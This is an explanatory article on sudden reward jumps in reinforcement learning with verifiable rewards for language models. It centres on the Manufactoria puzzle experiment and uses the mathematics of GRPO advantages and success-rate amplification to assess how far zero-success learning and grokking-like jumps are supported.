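# Sudden Jumps in Reward When Reinforcement Learning Starts From Zero Success in Language Models

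## Background: learning from checked answers, and what grokking means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model acts by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. For some tasks, a program can score the output by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of an open family of language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such scores. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its scores from a second network that imitates human judgements of quality. RLVR replaces that network with a checking function.

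RLVR normally starts from a model that already gets some answers right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with RLVR, began at 15.6% on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and reached 77.9%. In a few runs, the model instead fails every problem of some type for hundreds of training steps (the plateau), then solves most or all of them within a short time (the jump). *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria and calls the jump "grokking", a word that other researchers had coined for something rather different.

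### One training step

*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), describes an RLVR training step as follows. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from the dataset. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of complete answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model samples tokens at random. The checker scores each rollout. The trainer converts the scores into a positive or negative weight for each rollout, called the advantage, then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens from positively weighted rollouts more probable and tokens from negatively weighted ones less probable. The adjusted model generates the rollouts for the next batch.

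The model trains only on answers it has just produced, and nobody shows it a correct solution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts (sampled answers) each, or 512 answers in all. Sun and colleagues used 48 prompts, also with 16 rollouts each.

The weights come from a rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A score means little without something to compare it with. Earlier methods trained another large network to predict how well the model would do on each prompt, and measured each answer against the prediction. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group. If a group has G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

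$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The rule therefore has no means of crediting the one good step in a long answer; it pushes the whole answer up or down. A further device, clipping, limits how far a single update can move the probability of any token.

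Suppose a group has 16 answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. With one success, the mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, about −0.26. The values for other numbers of successes follow.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
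|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none present |

The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 in that calculation gives +3.75 for the lone success and −0.25 for each failure. Either way, a rare success gets a large push, and much of it comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the lone success would get only +0.94. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO towards prompts that the model gets almost entirely wrong or almost entirely right. Some researchers have proposed removing the division for that reason, though this weakens the signal from prompts where a few correct answers turn up among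 many failures.

### The zero-reward barrier

In the first row of the table, all 16 rollouts fail, so the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny positive number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With zero advantages, the update leaves the model unchanged, and it fails again on the same kind of prompt at the next step. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this state the zero-reward barrier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a path-finding task for which it never sampled a correct answer, and under an ordinary success-only reward its success rate was still zero at the end.

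Many training setups add a penalty to the loss for drifting away from the starting model. Verma notes that this penalty can keep the displayed loss changing even when the part of the update that depends on reward is zero. The penalty doesn't help the model learn the task, because it contains no information about which answers are correct. Formatting rewards can still teach the model something when every answer is wrong, but only about formatting. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward added points for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, so a group of 16 wrong answers could still have unequal scores.

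A flat reward curve is weak evidence that a run has hit the barrier, as two of Verma's runs show. In one, the reward was 0.000 for 156 steps, and there was no gradient because all rollouts in each group scored the same. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics, and about seventy percent of steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma had already written the order to stop this run, but the remaining steps contained groups with both successes and failures, and the model was improving steadily on those. It is more useful to track the share of groups in which all rollouts score the same, which the average reward does not reveal.

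### Measuring "never"

To say that a model never solves a problem, one has to say how often it tried. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a programming problem that its model, Codex, solved with probability 0.005 per attempt. At that rate, a hundred attempts have about a 39% chance of including a success. Across the paper's benchmark of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

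In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the fraction of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct answer. They used 200 samples per problem. If exactly one of the 200 is correct, the estimate for k = 100 is 0.5, because half of all selections of 100 include it. Putting 1/200 into the simpler formula would give 0.39, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

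Sun and colleagues report a pass@128 of zero for their base model (the model before reinforcement learning) on the Manufactoria puzzles that it later learned to solve. This is strong evidence that the base model would fail these puzzles in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it could never produce a solution, because a model with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of solving a given problem would also nearly always fail all 128 attempts at it.

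A model can't learn from a group of answers whose rewards are all zero. When Sun and colleagues trained on the full-pass reward (1 if a program passes every test, 0 otherwise) from the beginning, the run stagnated. If a model does learn after seeming to start from zero success, there are only a few possible explanations. The success rate may have been tiny but not zero, in which case enough sampling will produce a group with one success, which gets an advantage of +3.87. The trainer may have used a more forgiving reward for part of the run, so that some failures scored higher than others. Or the batch may have contained other prompts on which the model sometimes succeeded. All prompts share one set of parameters, so an update from an easy prompt can change what the model does on a hard one.

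### Grokking in its first sense

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small neural networks to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with about 400,000 parameters. It trained on half of all the equations, each with its correct answer, and was tested on the other half. Each number was given to it as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about digits or order.

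The network fitted the training half of the equations almost perfectly in fewer than a thousand steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near a million. For most of the run, the network had memorised its examples and could do little else. It began to answer equations it had never seen long after people would normally have stopped training.

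The length of the wait depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one more percent lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With plentiful data, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together, with little or no grokking. For a few operations, the network never generalised within the training budget.

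Later work suggested that grokking is less sudden than it appears. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) recounts how Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked modular addition. They found that the network represented addition as rotation round a circle, and that training had passed through three phases, which were memorisation, formation of this circular mechanism, and clean-up. The mechanism was already forming before test accuracy began to rise, which researchers call hidden progress.

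### What carries over to reinforcement learning

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists the features that lead researchers to regard a learning curve as more grokking-like: a long gap between good training performance and good test performance, near-perfect training performance, and an abrupt rise at the end. An RLVR jump of the kind Sun and colleagues describe has only the abrupt rise. Before the jump, the model fails on the same problems it trains on, so the training reward itself stays flat and there is no gap between training and test performance.

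In RLVR, the model also does not memorise a training set first. Power and colleagues gave their network the right answer to every training equation, and it could store those answers. In RLVR the prompts come without answers, and under a success-only reward, a group of attempts that all fail gives the model nothing to store. The open question in the supervised case is why a network that already fits its examples later moves to a solution that generalises, whereas in reinforcement learning it is where the first usable signal comes from. Explanations of grokking that depend on competition between a memorising solution and a generalising one therefore do not transfer to a model that has memorised nothing. Researchers who look for grokking in ordinary language-model pre-training face a related difficulty because there is no natural split between training and test examples. *A Pre-Training Analogue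 of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) had to construct a substitute based on whether phrases appeared word for word in the training text.

Reward jumps still loosely resemble grokking, in that a long plateau ends in a sudden change and something may have been building up in between. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense when it describes "grokking-type phase transitions" in reward. The full-pass reward could hide progress, because a program that passes nine tests out of ten scores the same as one that passes none. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* makes a similar point about supervised grokking, which often looks dramatic in large part because performance is measured by accuracy, and looks less remarkable in plots of the loss.

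A jump in accuracy can come from a change in the training setup. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when its trainers doubled the maximum answer length. Single runs can also mislead. Ootani, working with a network of fewer than 12,000 parameters, found that one arithmetic task looked impossible, with no success in ten runs, until the training set grew from about 8% of the table to 40%. The network then learned the task almost perfectly. Three striking findings from Ootani's early runs, including the apparent impossibility of this task, did not hold up when the runs were repeated with different random seeds. Repeating a run ten times takes little computation at that size but a great deal for a language model with several billion parameters.

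Researchers also disagree about what a jump in RLVR would prove. Some think RLVR only refines abilities latent in the base model, while others think it can add reasoning that the base model lacked. Sun and colleagues offer the Manufactoria result as evidence for the second view, but they grant that in easier settings RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities.

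## The Manufactoria experiment

The run that gave reward jumps the name "grokking" used one small language model and one type of puzzle. *DELTA-Code* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a version of *RL Grokking Recipe* under another title, introduced a benchmark called DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before. Ordinary collections of mathematics and coding problems mix many topics and levels of difficulty, so when a model's average score rises, it is hard to tell whether the model learned something new or became more reliable at things it could already do. DELTA is divided into families, each made by varying the details of a few starting problems or a template, so all the problems in a family call for roughly the same technique. The families cover Manufactoria puzzles, simulations of bouncing objects, competitive programming, database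 queries and formal proofs. Sun and colleagues used Manufactoria to study learning from zero success.

### The puzzle, with a worked example

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured segments, and the factory must accept or reject the robot according to those colours. Sun and colleagues replaced the original game's two-dimensional factory layout with a small text language they created.

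A program in this language is a list of named nodes, each specifying where the robot goes next. A puller node removes the segment at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to its colour. One type of puller handles red and blue, and the other handles yellow and green. A painter node adds a segment to the back of the tape. A robot is accepted if it reaches the end node with its tape in the state the puzzle requires, and rejected if it hits a dead end or loops forever. The language has no variables or arithmetic, so a program can store information only in the robot's position and the tape's contents.

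The HAS family asks for a program that accepts a tape if a given pattern of colours appears anywhere on it. Sun and colleagues print two answers for the pattern BRRR (one blue segment followed by three red ones), one from the base model and one from the same model after training. In the trained model's program, a robot waits at the following node when the last segment it gave up was a blue one that might begin the pattern:

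```
PULLER_RB s1:
    [R] s2
    [B] s1
    [EMPTY] yg1
```

If the next segment is red, two colours of the pattern have matched and the robot moves to s2. If it is blue, the robot stays at s1, because that segment might be the start of BRRR. The third line covers a tape that is empty or has yellow or green at the front. It leads to a yellow/green puller, which removes the yellow or green segment and restarts the search. The comparison of the two programs below ignores yellow and green.

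| Node | Matched so far | Trained model, next is B | Trained model, next is R | Base model, next is B | Base model, next is R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | nothing | s1 | s0 | s1 | reject |
| s1 | B | s1 | s2 | reject | s2 |
| s2 | BR | s1 | s3 | reject | s3 |
| s3 | BRR | s1 | accept | reject | accept |

The tape BRBRRR contains the pattern from its third segment onwards. In the trained model's program, the first two segments bring the robot to s2, the second blue sends it back to s1, and the three reds carry it through s2 and s3 to the end node. The base model's program rejects this tape at the third segment. It can accept only tapes that start with BRRR, although the base model's accompanying explanation lists BBRRR as accepted. As printed, the program also lacks the keyword that marks each node as a puller.

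The trained model's program, oddly, never sends a robot to a dead end. When the tape runs out without a match, the robot circles between two pullers forever, which counts as a rejection under the rules.

### How new the task was

Sun and colleagues argue that no model could have seen these puzzles in pretraining. Solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites. They invented the text language and designed new puzzle families instead of converting the game's levels. They also argue that a language with so few node types requires strategies unlike those of conventional programming.

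The first points are convincing for the text of the puzzles and their solutions, but the language is less of an obstacle than its novelty suggests, since every prompt includes a full description of it and a short example program. The argument about strategy is weaker for HAS than for some of the other families. Searching for a pattern by moving between numbered states is a standard technique in computer science, and the trained model's answer describes the problem as string matching with finite automata. The base model's failed answer also proposes a finite-state machine, so it had the right general idea but made mistakes in the syntax and in handling a partial match that breaks off. One printed answer can't show how typical this was, but it suggests that the model had less to discover than "entirely novel" implies.

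Sun and colleagues sorted their 14 Manufactoria families into four tiers by the average performance of four language models, and HAS was in the second easiest. Only GPT-5 had non-trivial success on the third tier, which includes tasks such as putting BR at the front of a tape that a program can only extend from the back. None of the four models solved the hardest tier, where the puzzles include adding 8 to a binary number written in red and blue. The zero success rate in the main experiment therefore came from a small model attempting a moderately easy family.

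### Three ways of rewarding the same model

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters. Sun and colleagues made 742 HAS problems for training and 100 for testing. If the base model's pass@128 of zero was measured on the 100 test problems, all 12,800 attempts failed, which is still statistically compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%. At that rate, training with 768 answers per step (48 prompts with 16 rollouts each) would produce a correct answer about once every five or six steps.

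The main comparison varied only the reward. With the full-pass reward from the first step, training stagnated. With partial credit throughout, where the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, the model improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off. By then its programs passed more of the tests than before, but fewer than one in 10,000 passed all of them.

In the third condition, Sun and colleagues used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the full-pass reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose abruptly. Further training brought the model to a full-pass rate of 100%, which neither reward achieved alone.

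During the 450-step plateau, the model trained on 48 prompts per step, for a total of 21,600 prompts, or about 29 passes through the 742 training problems. With 16 rollouts per prompt, it made about 466 attempts at each problem and roughly 346,000 attempts in all. This was far more sampling than the pass@128 measurement used, and the warm-up had already changed the model before these attempts.

A success rate "below 1%" can also cover very different cases. At just under 1%, a step would contain about seven correct programs, which is plenty for GRPO. At 0.01%, the upper limit that Sun and colleagues give for partial credit alone, a correct program would appear about once in 13 steps. Both would look like a flat line at the bottom of a chart that runs from zero to one. Sun and colleagues also give the success rate at the end of the warm-up as below 1%, so readers can't tell how often the model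 was succeeding when the second phase began.

Further runs suggest that the model solved some problems during the plateau. Sun and colleagues tried experience replay, which saves correct answers and adds up to three of the most recent ones to the group when the same problem comes up again. With replay, the jump came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly. Replay has no effect until the model has solved a problem, so it could have made the jump come earlier only if the model was already writing some correct programs during the plateau.

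Another variant combined replay with feedback from the checker. When the model finished a program, the trainer removed the marker that ends an answer, inserted information such as the failed tests, and let the model continue writing. This also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. In a common failure, the model repeated its original program after receiving the feedback.

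Essentially the same program, with different colours filled in, solves all the HAS problems, which helps explain how success could spread through the whole training set at once. Sun and colleagues think a large mixed dataset would make such a jump less likely, because training would return to each hard problem too rarely. It would also make a jump harder to see, since the easier problems would dominate the average. They recommend that researchers separately track the problems a base model never solves.

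### Repeats on other problems and another model

Sun and colleagues report similarly shaped curves in three other settings. In one, they kept the HAS problems but replaced the model with Nemotron-14B, which comes from a different model family and is more than three times the size. Its success rate on the training problems also stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly, so the jump is unlikely to depend on something specific to the Qwen model.

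Another run trained the original Qwen model on REGEX, a Manufactoria family with 560 training problems. In a typical puzzle, the model must write a program that accepts a tape only if the whole tape matches a pattern, such as one or more copies of RBR followed by an optional B. After a long plateau, success rose sharply and settled at a high level, but it collapsed as training continued.

The collapse shows that near-perfect reward is not necessarily a stable end point, but Sun and colleagues do not identify its cause. They take it as a sign that such runs need some form of stabilisation, or need to stop once the model has converged. Their settings gave zero weight to the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so this penalty could not help keep the model near a working solution. That may have contributed to the collapse, but the HAS runs had the same setting, and testing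 the idea would require a comparison with the penalty switched on.

REGEX also differs from HAS in its starting success rate. Sun and colleagues use it as their example of a family on which the base model has a small but non-zero chance of success. In a separate comparison on REGEX, training on the full-pass reward from the start made progress, though slowly and with occasional setbacks. A 100-step warm-up made the improvement faster and steadier. The REGEX results therefore show that a long plateau can precede a jump, but not that a model can escape from zero success.

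The third setting, BouncingSim, differs even more from the HAS experiment. The model writes an ordinary Python function that predicts where an object bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. Depending on the problem family, the object spins, the container rotates or moves, gravity acts, or there are several objects or containers. Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 6,000 problems at the lowest difficulty, 1,000 from each of six families. After a plateau, the full-pass rate jumped to about 0.7 near step 200.

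The base model already solved some of the basic problems, so this run never faced a complete zero-reward barrier, and Sun and colleagues used the full-pass reward from the start without a warm-up. The plateau also involved much less repetition, since 200 steps cover 9,600 prompts, or 1.6 passes through the training set, compared with 29 for HAS. Python and elementary mechanics are also familiar material for a language model. BouncingSim is good evidence that sharp rises occur outside an invented puzzle language, but it provides little evidence about how a model starts learning when it has never succeeded.

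That leaves HAS as the case that supports the claim about zero success, and the recipe did not work on every family that started there. On PREPEND, a harder family that asks for colours at the front of the tape, partial credit rose modestly and then levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Another experiment replaced the warm-up with training on easier puzzle families, and the model mastered HAS only when one of those families resembled it.

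### How much weight the result can bear

The HAS result is strongest as evidence that such a jump can happen. One run went from no successes in 128 attempts per problem to a success rate of 100%, which is enough to show this, whatever a second run might find. A scoring accident is also an unlikely explanation, since the model's program has to give the right result on every test. The printed BRRR program is correct, as readers can check by following the table above.

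Claims about the cause and timing of the jump need more than one training run per condition. The published settings list a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and Sun and colleagues state that they changed only the data, the model and the scoring across all experiments. They average each evaluation score over four runs, but these appear to be four rounds of sampling from a trained model, which would not show whether a second training run would also have jumped. The comparison with experience replay has the same problem, because an earlier jump in one run is weak evidence of an effect of replay if the timing varies a lot by chance.

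In supervised grokking, the step at which a network generalises varies a lot between seeds. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained the same two-layer network with five seeds. One run generalised at step 34,000, another only at step 212,000, and one never did within the step budget. With an eight-layer network, three of five runs generalised. These networks learned from labelled examples, so the size of the spread may not carry over to RLVR. But rollouts are random too, and when successes are rare, a lucky one could plausibly make the whole process happen sooner. Ootani argues that evidence for grokking should be measured as the share of seeds on which it occurs, with the numerical environment held fixed. By that standard, the three-way comparison on HAS provides one observation per condition.

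This matters most for the failed condition, because a run that has stagnated looks the same as a run that would have jumped much later. REGEX shows that training on the full-pass reward alone can be slow but still succeed. For HAS, the zero-reward argument makes stagnation more likely. Running several seeds and counting the correct programs at each step would distinguish the two possibilities better than the shape of the reward curve does.

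The lack of repeats is probably due to the computing time required. Each run used 16 Nvidia H100 processors and took about three days per 1,000 steps, or about 1,150 processor-hours. At that pace, the 450-step plateau would have lasted about 32 hours. Running the three HAS conditions for 1,000 steps with ten seeds each would take nearly 35,000 processor-hours.

The curves for the repeats on REGEX, BouncingSim and Nemotron-14B plot success on the training problems, so on their own they cannot show whether performance on unseen problems rose at the same moment. For BouncingSim, the trained model later solved 70–85% of fresh problems at the difficulty it had trained on, so the gain was not confined to the training set. For HAS, the printed success on BRRR is an answer to a test problem. HAS test problems differ from training problems mainly in the pattern of colours, so a good test score shows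 that the model can apply the method to new patterns. Sun and colleagues use other tests to examine whether it can apply the method to a different kind of puzzle.

The experiment has appeared under several titles, which can make it look like more than one study. Its title is *DELTA* in the NeurIPS 2025 listing, and Sun and colleagues published it at ICLR 2026 as *RL Grokking Recipe*. The NeurIPS abstract describes the same benchmark and jump. Sun and colleagues have released their code, but as of December 2026 no other group appears to have published a rerun of the HAS experiment.

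## How a tiny success rate stays hidden and then grows into a jump

The apparent jump from no success to full success in the HAS run could have started from a success rate above zero but too small to notice. If each correct program made the next one slightly more likely, such a rate would produce much the same curve. Two calculations show how much this can explain. The first gives the largest success rate that a test could miss, and the second gives how fast training raises a rate of that size.

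### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any p for which this probability is below 0.05. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a cutoff of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 128 failed attempts at a single puzzle, the limit is 2.3%. A model with that success rate would still fail all 128 attempts about one time in twenty. If all 100 HAS test problems had 128 attempts each, the 12,800 failures lower the limit to 0.023%, but only for the average success rate across the problems. That average could come from one problem with a success rate of 2.3% and 99 with a rate of zero.

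Training draws far more samples than such a test. Sun and colleagues give limits of 0.01% and 1% for the success rate, which would mean about 35 and 3,500 correct programs over the 450-step plateau. The growth calculation has to cover that whole range.

### How a small rate grows

Amplification means making correct answers that the model already samples, however rarely, more frequent. The simplest model of it replaces the network's billions of parameters with a single number θ, which sets the success rate through the sigmoid function:

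$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

θ is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is −9.2 when p is 0.01%, −4.6 when p is 1%, and 0 when p is 50%. Measured in θ, 1% is therefore the halfway point between 0.01% and 50%, although a chart of p would show almost nothing happening before it.

The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, moves θ in proportion to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p). With learning rate η and training time t, that gives dθ/dt = ηp(1 − p). Multiplying by the slope once more turns the change in θ into a change in p:

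$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

While p is small, the right-hand side is nearly ηp². One factor of p comes from sampling, because the model finds successes to learn from in proportion to p. The other comes from the sigmoid, because a given change in θ changes the odds by a fixed percentage, which is a tiny absolute change when the odds are tiny.

Each success multiplies a small success rate by roughly the same factor, so every doubling takes about the same number of successes, and successes arrive twice as fast after each doubling. This one rule produces both the long slow start and the jump. The success rate reaches 50% after a time of about 1/(ηp₀), where p₀ is the starting rate. If training starts at 0.01%, the rate takes half of that time to reach 0.02% and stays below 1% for 99% of it.

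Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, found these squared terms in small decision problems years before the term RLVR was in use. They traced the plateaus to the way a reinforcement learner produces its own training data, so that a learner that performs poorly gathers little useful data. When they trained the same small system on labelled answers, both the sampling factor and the plateaus disappeared.

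GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which strengthens the push from rare successes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages for the ideal case in which the trainer knows p exactly. A success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and multiplying the plain policy gradient by this weight gives

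$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation from a one-parameter model and solves it exactly. The time to reach 50% success is now about 2/(η√p₀), and a run that starts at 0.01% spends 90% of that time below 1%.

Rejection fine-tuning samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this amounts to maximising log p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, while REINFORCE maximises p and idealised GRPO maximises the arcsine of √p. Maximising log p removes the sampling factor from the gradient.

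| Method | Growth of p | Approximate time to 50% | Time from 0.01%, in units of 1/η | Share of that time below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | ηp²(1 − p)² | 1/(ηp₀) | 10,000 | 99% |
| Idealised GRPO | η(p(1 − p))^(3/2) | 2/(η√p₀) | 200 | 90% |
| Imitating successes | ηp(1 − p)² | ln(1/p₀)/η | 10 | 45% |

The last column is the safest to compare because the shares do not depend on the learning rate η. The times do, and a rate that suits one method may be wrong for another. Zheng (2026) warns in *RL2ML* that comparing such methods at the same learning rate can confuse a better objective with a larger step.

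Davis and Recht point out that, for a single question, all three methods have the same best possible outcome, which is to put all the probability on correct answers. The choice of p, log p or the arcsine affects only how training gets there, including any plateau along the way.

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast between the first and last rows on image classification. They trained a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 whenever it sampled the right label. The labels also let them compute the exact gradient of log p. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time. From that starting point, plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of samples per image, while training with the exact gradient of log p improved steadily.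 The experiment isolates the effect of the sampling factor, although an image classifier is very different from a language model writing programs.

Imitating successes saves fewer samples than the table suggests. To follow the gradient of log p exactly, Davis and Recht's procedure keeps sampling until it finds a set number of correct answers, and at a success rate of 0.01% each correct answer takes 10,000 attempts on average. The total number of attempts over training is again proportional to 1/p₀. The plateau disappears from a chart of training steps because the long search for correct answers now happens within each step.

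### Groups of 16 are too small for the square root

Idealised GRPO also uses the true mean and standard deviation of the reward, which a real trainer has to estimate from a group of rollouts. 16 rollouts are far too few to estimate a success rate of 0.01%. A group gives a training signal only if it contains both a success and a failure. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the probability of this as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the success rate and N is the group size. The paper uses the formula to argue for training near a 50% success rate, but it also applies at very low rates. For 16 rollouts and a rate of 0.01%, the probability is 0.16%, or about one group in 625. The rate has to reach about 4% before half of all groups contain a success.

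Davis and Recht derive the weight that real groups produce on average. For a group of M rollouts, leaving out the small constant that prevents division by zero, their formula becomes

$$\kappa(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1}\left(\sqrt{\frac{M-s-1}{s+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{M-s}}\right)\binom{M-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{M-1-s}$$

where s is the number of successes among the other rollouts in the group. The success rate then grows at ηκ(p)p²(1 − p)². As p approaches zero, only the term with s = 0 survives, and κ approaches √(M − 1). For a group of 16 this is 3.87, the advantage of a lone success.

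The idealised weight is 100 at a success rate of 0.01% and 10 at 1%. With groups of 16, the real weight is 3.87 at 0.01% and still 3.73 at 1%. The two are close only when successes are common. At 10%, the idealised weight is 3.3 and the real weight is 2.8. Through nearly all of the plateau, GRPO with this group size behaves like plain policy gradient with a learning rate about four times as high. Going from 0.01% to 50% takes 200/η with the idealised weight and about 2,600/η with the real one. In the real case, the success rate is below 1% for almost 99% of that time.

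Changing the formula for the advantages can't fully solve this. Zheng considers methods that multiply the update from the successful answers by any number that depends only on how many successes the group contains. The average weight of every such method is a polynomial in p, so it stays finite at p = 0. Following the gradient of log p would require a weight of 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, averages over the successful answers alone. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.01%, its weight is about 16, while 1/p is 10,000. The remaining option is more rollouts. *SERA* (2026), which starts from the same shortfall, moves rollouts from easy prompts to hard ones within a fixed budget. In its illustration, a prompt can get up to 64 rollouts, which would raise MaxRL's limit from 16 to 64, still far below 10,000.

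These weights are averages, so they describe any single stretch of training poorly. At a 0.01% success rate, the model gets no signal for about a dozen steps, and then one correct program produces an update. Zheng measures the size of that update by how far it moves the model in the average direction of the successful answers. When one of 16 answers succeeds, the size is 1/16 for plain policy gradient, about 0.24 for GRPO, and 1 for MaxRL.

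Luck therefore matters at the start. At a 0.01% success rate, the first 100 steps would contain about eight successes, but five or eleven would not be unusual. A run with eleven then has a higher success rate than a run with five, so its next successes come sooner and the early difference grows. Even if amplification explained the whole HAS curve, runs that differ only in their random seed could have plateaus of quite different lengths.

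### A straight line in 1/p

Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when "the model discovers the key strategy to solve the family". Steady amplification of a tiny success rate also produces a plateau and then a jump, without any such moment. The shape of the reward curve therefore can't show which account is correct, though a different plot of the same data might.

While successes are rare, the success rate p grows at a rate dp/dt that is close to a constant times p². The rate of change of 1/p is −1/p² times dp/dt, so the squares cancel and 1/p falls by about the same amount at every step. A chart of 1/p against training steps is therefore close to a straight line. If the success rate starts at 0.01% and reaches 1% after 450 steps, 1/p starts at 10,000 and falls by 22 per step, reaching about 5,000 at the midpoint. If instead nothing improves until a discovery at the end, 1/p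 stays near 10,000 and then drops sharply.

Distinguishing steady amplification from a constant success rate requires counting correct programs, but in this example the early counts would help little. Over the first 225 steps, the expected count is about 24 under steady amplification and 17 under a constant rate of 0.01%, a difference that chance could easily produce. By step 400, the expected counts are 74 and 31. The counts therefore become informative late in the plateau, while the reward curve still looks flat.

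The sharpness of the jump is also informative. The figures below assume 768 rollouts per step, in groups of 16, and a success rate that takes exactly 450 steps to reach 1%.

| Success rate at the start of the plateau | Relative rise in the success rate per correct program | Steps from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 60 |
| 0.5% | 0.03% | 550 |

All three cases have the same plateau length because the learning speed in the one-parameter model is free to vary, but they differ in how long the rise afterward takes. A start at 0.5% produces a climb too slow to call a jump, while a start at 0.01% produces a climb that ends within a few steps. The length of the rise therefore gives an estimate of the starting rate, and the number of correct programs in the early steps gives a separate one. If the two estimates clearly disagreed, that would be evidence against amplification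 at a constant rate.

If the 1/p line suddenly steepens, the model is learning more from each success than before, or something other than successes on these problems is raising the success rate. Acquiring a missing skill could cause this, as could updates from other prompts. If the line flattens, the same few problems may be producing all the successes, and the gains may no longer be spreading. Tasks that need several steps in sequence follow different growth laws, which may not produce a straight line.

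The test also works best on problems of similar difficulty. Problems with much higher success rates than the rest improve first and raise the average faster than the formula predicts, then stop adding to its growth once the model has mastered them. The line for the average therefore bends even if each problem alone would give a straight one. HAS is a good candidate for the test because nearly the same program solves every puzzle, but a mixed set of mathematics problems is a poor one. Even a straight line would show only that earlier successes led to later ones at a constant rate, not whether the procedure they contained was new to the model.

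### Where a single parameter is too simple

A family-wide jump requires that a success on one puzzle helps with the others, which is an assumption built into the one-parameter model. Shared parameters make this possible. If each of the 742 training puzzles had its own θ instead, each would stay on its plateau for a time that depended on its starting success rate and on luck, and the average across puzzles would probably climb gradually.

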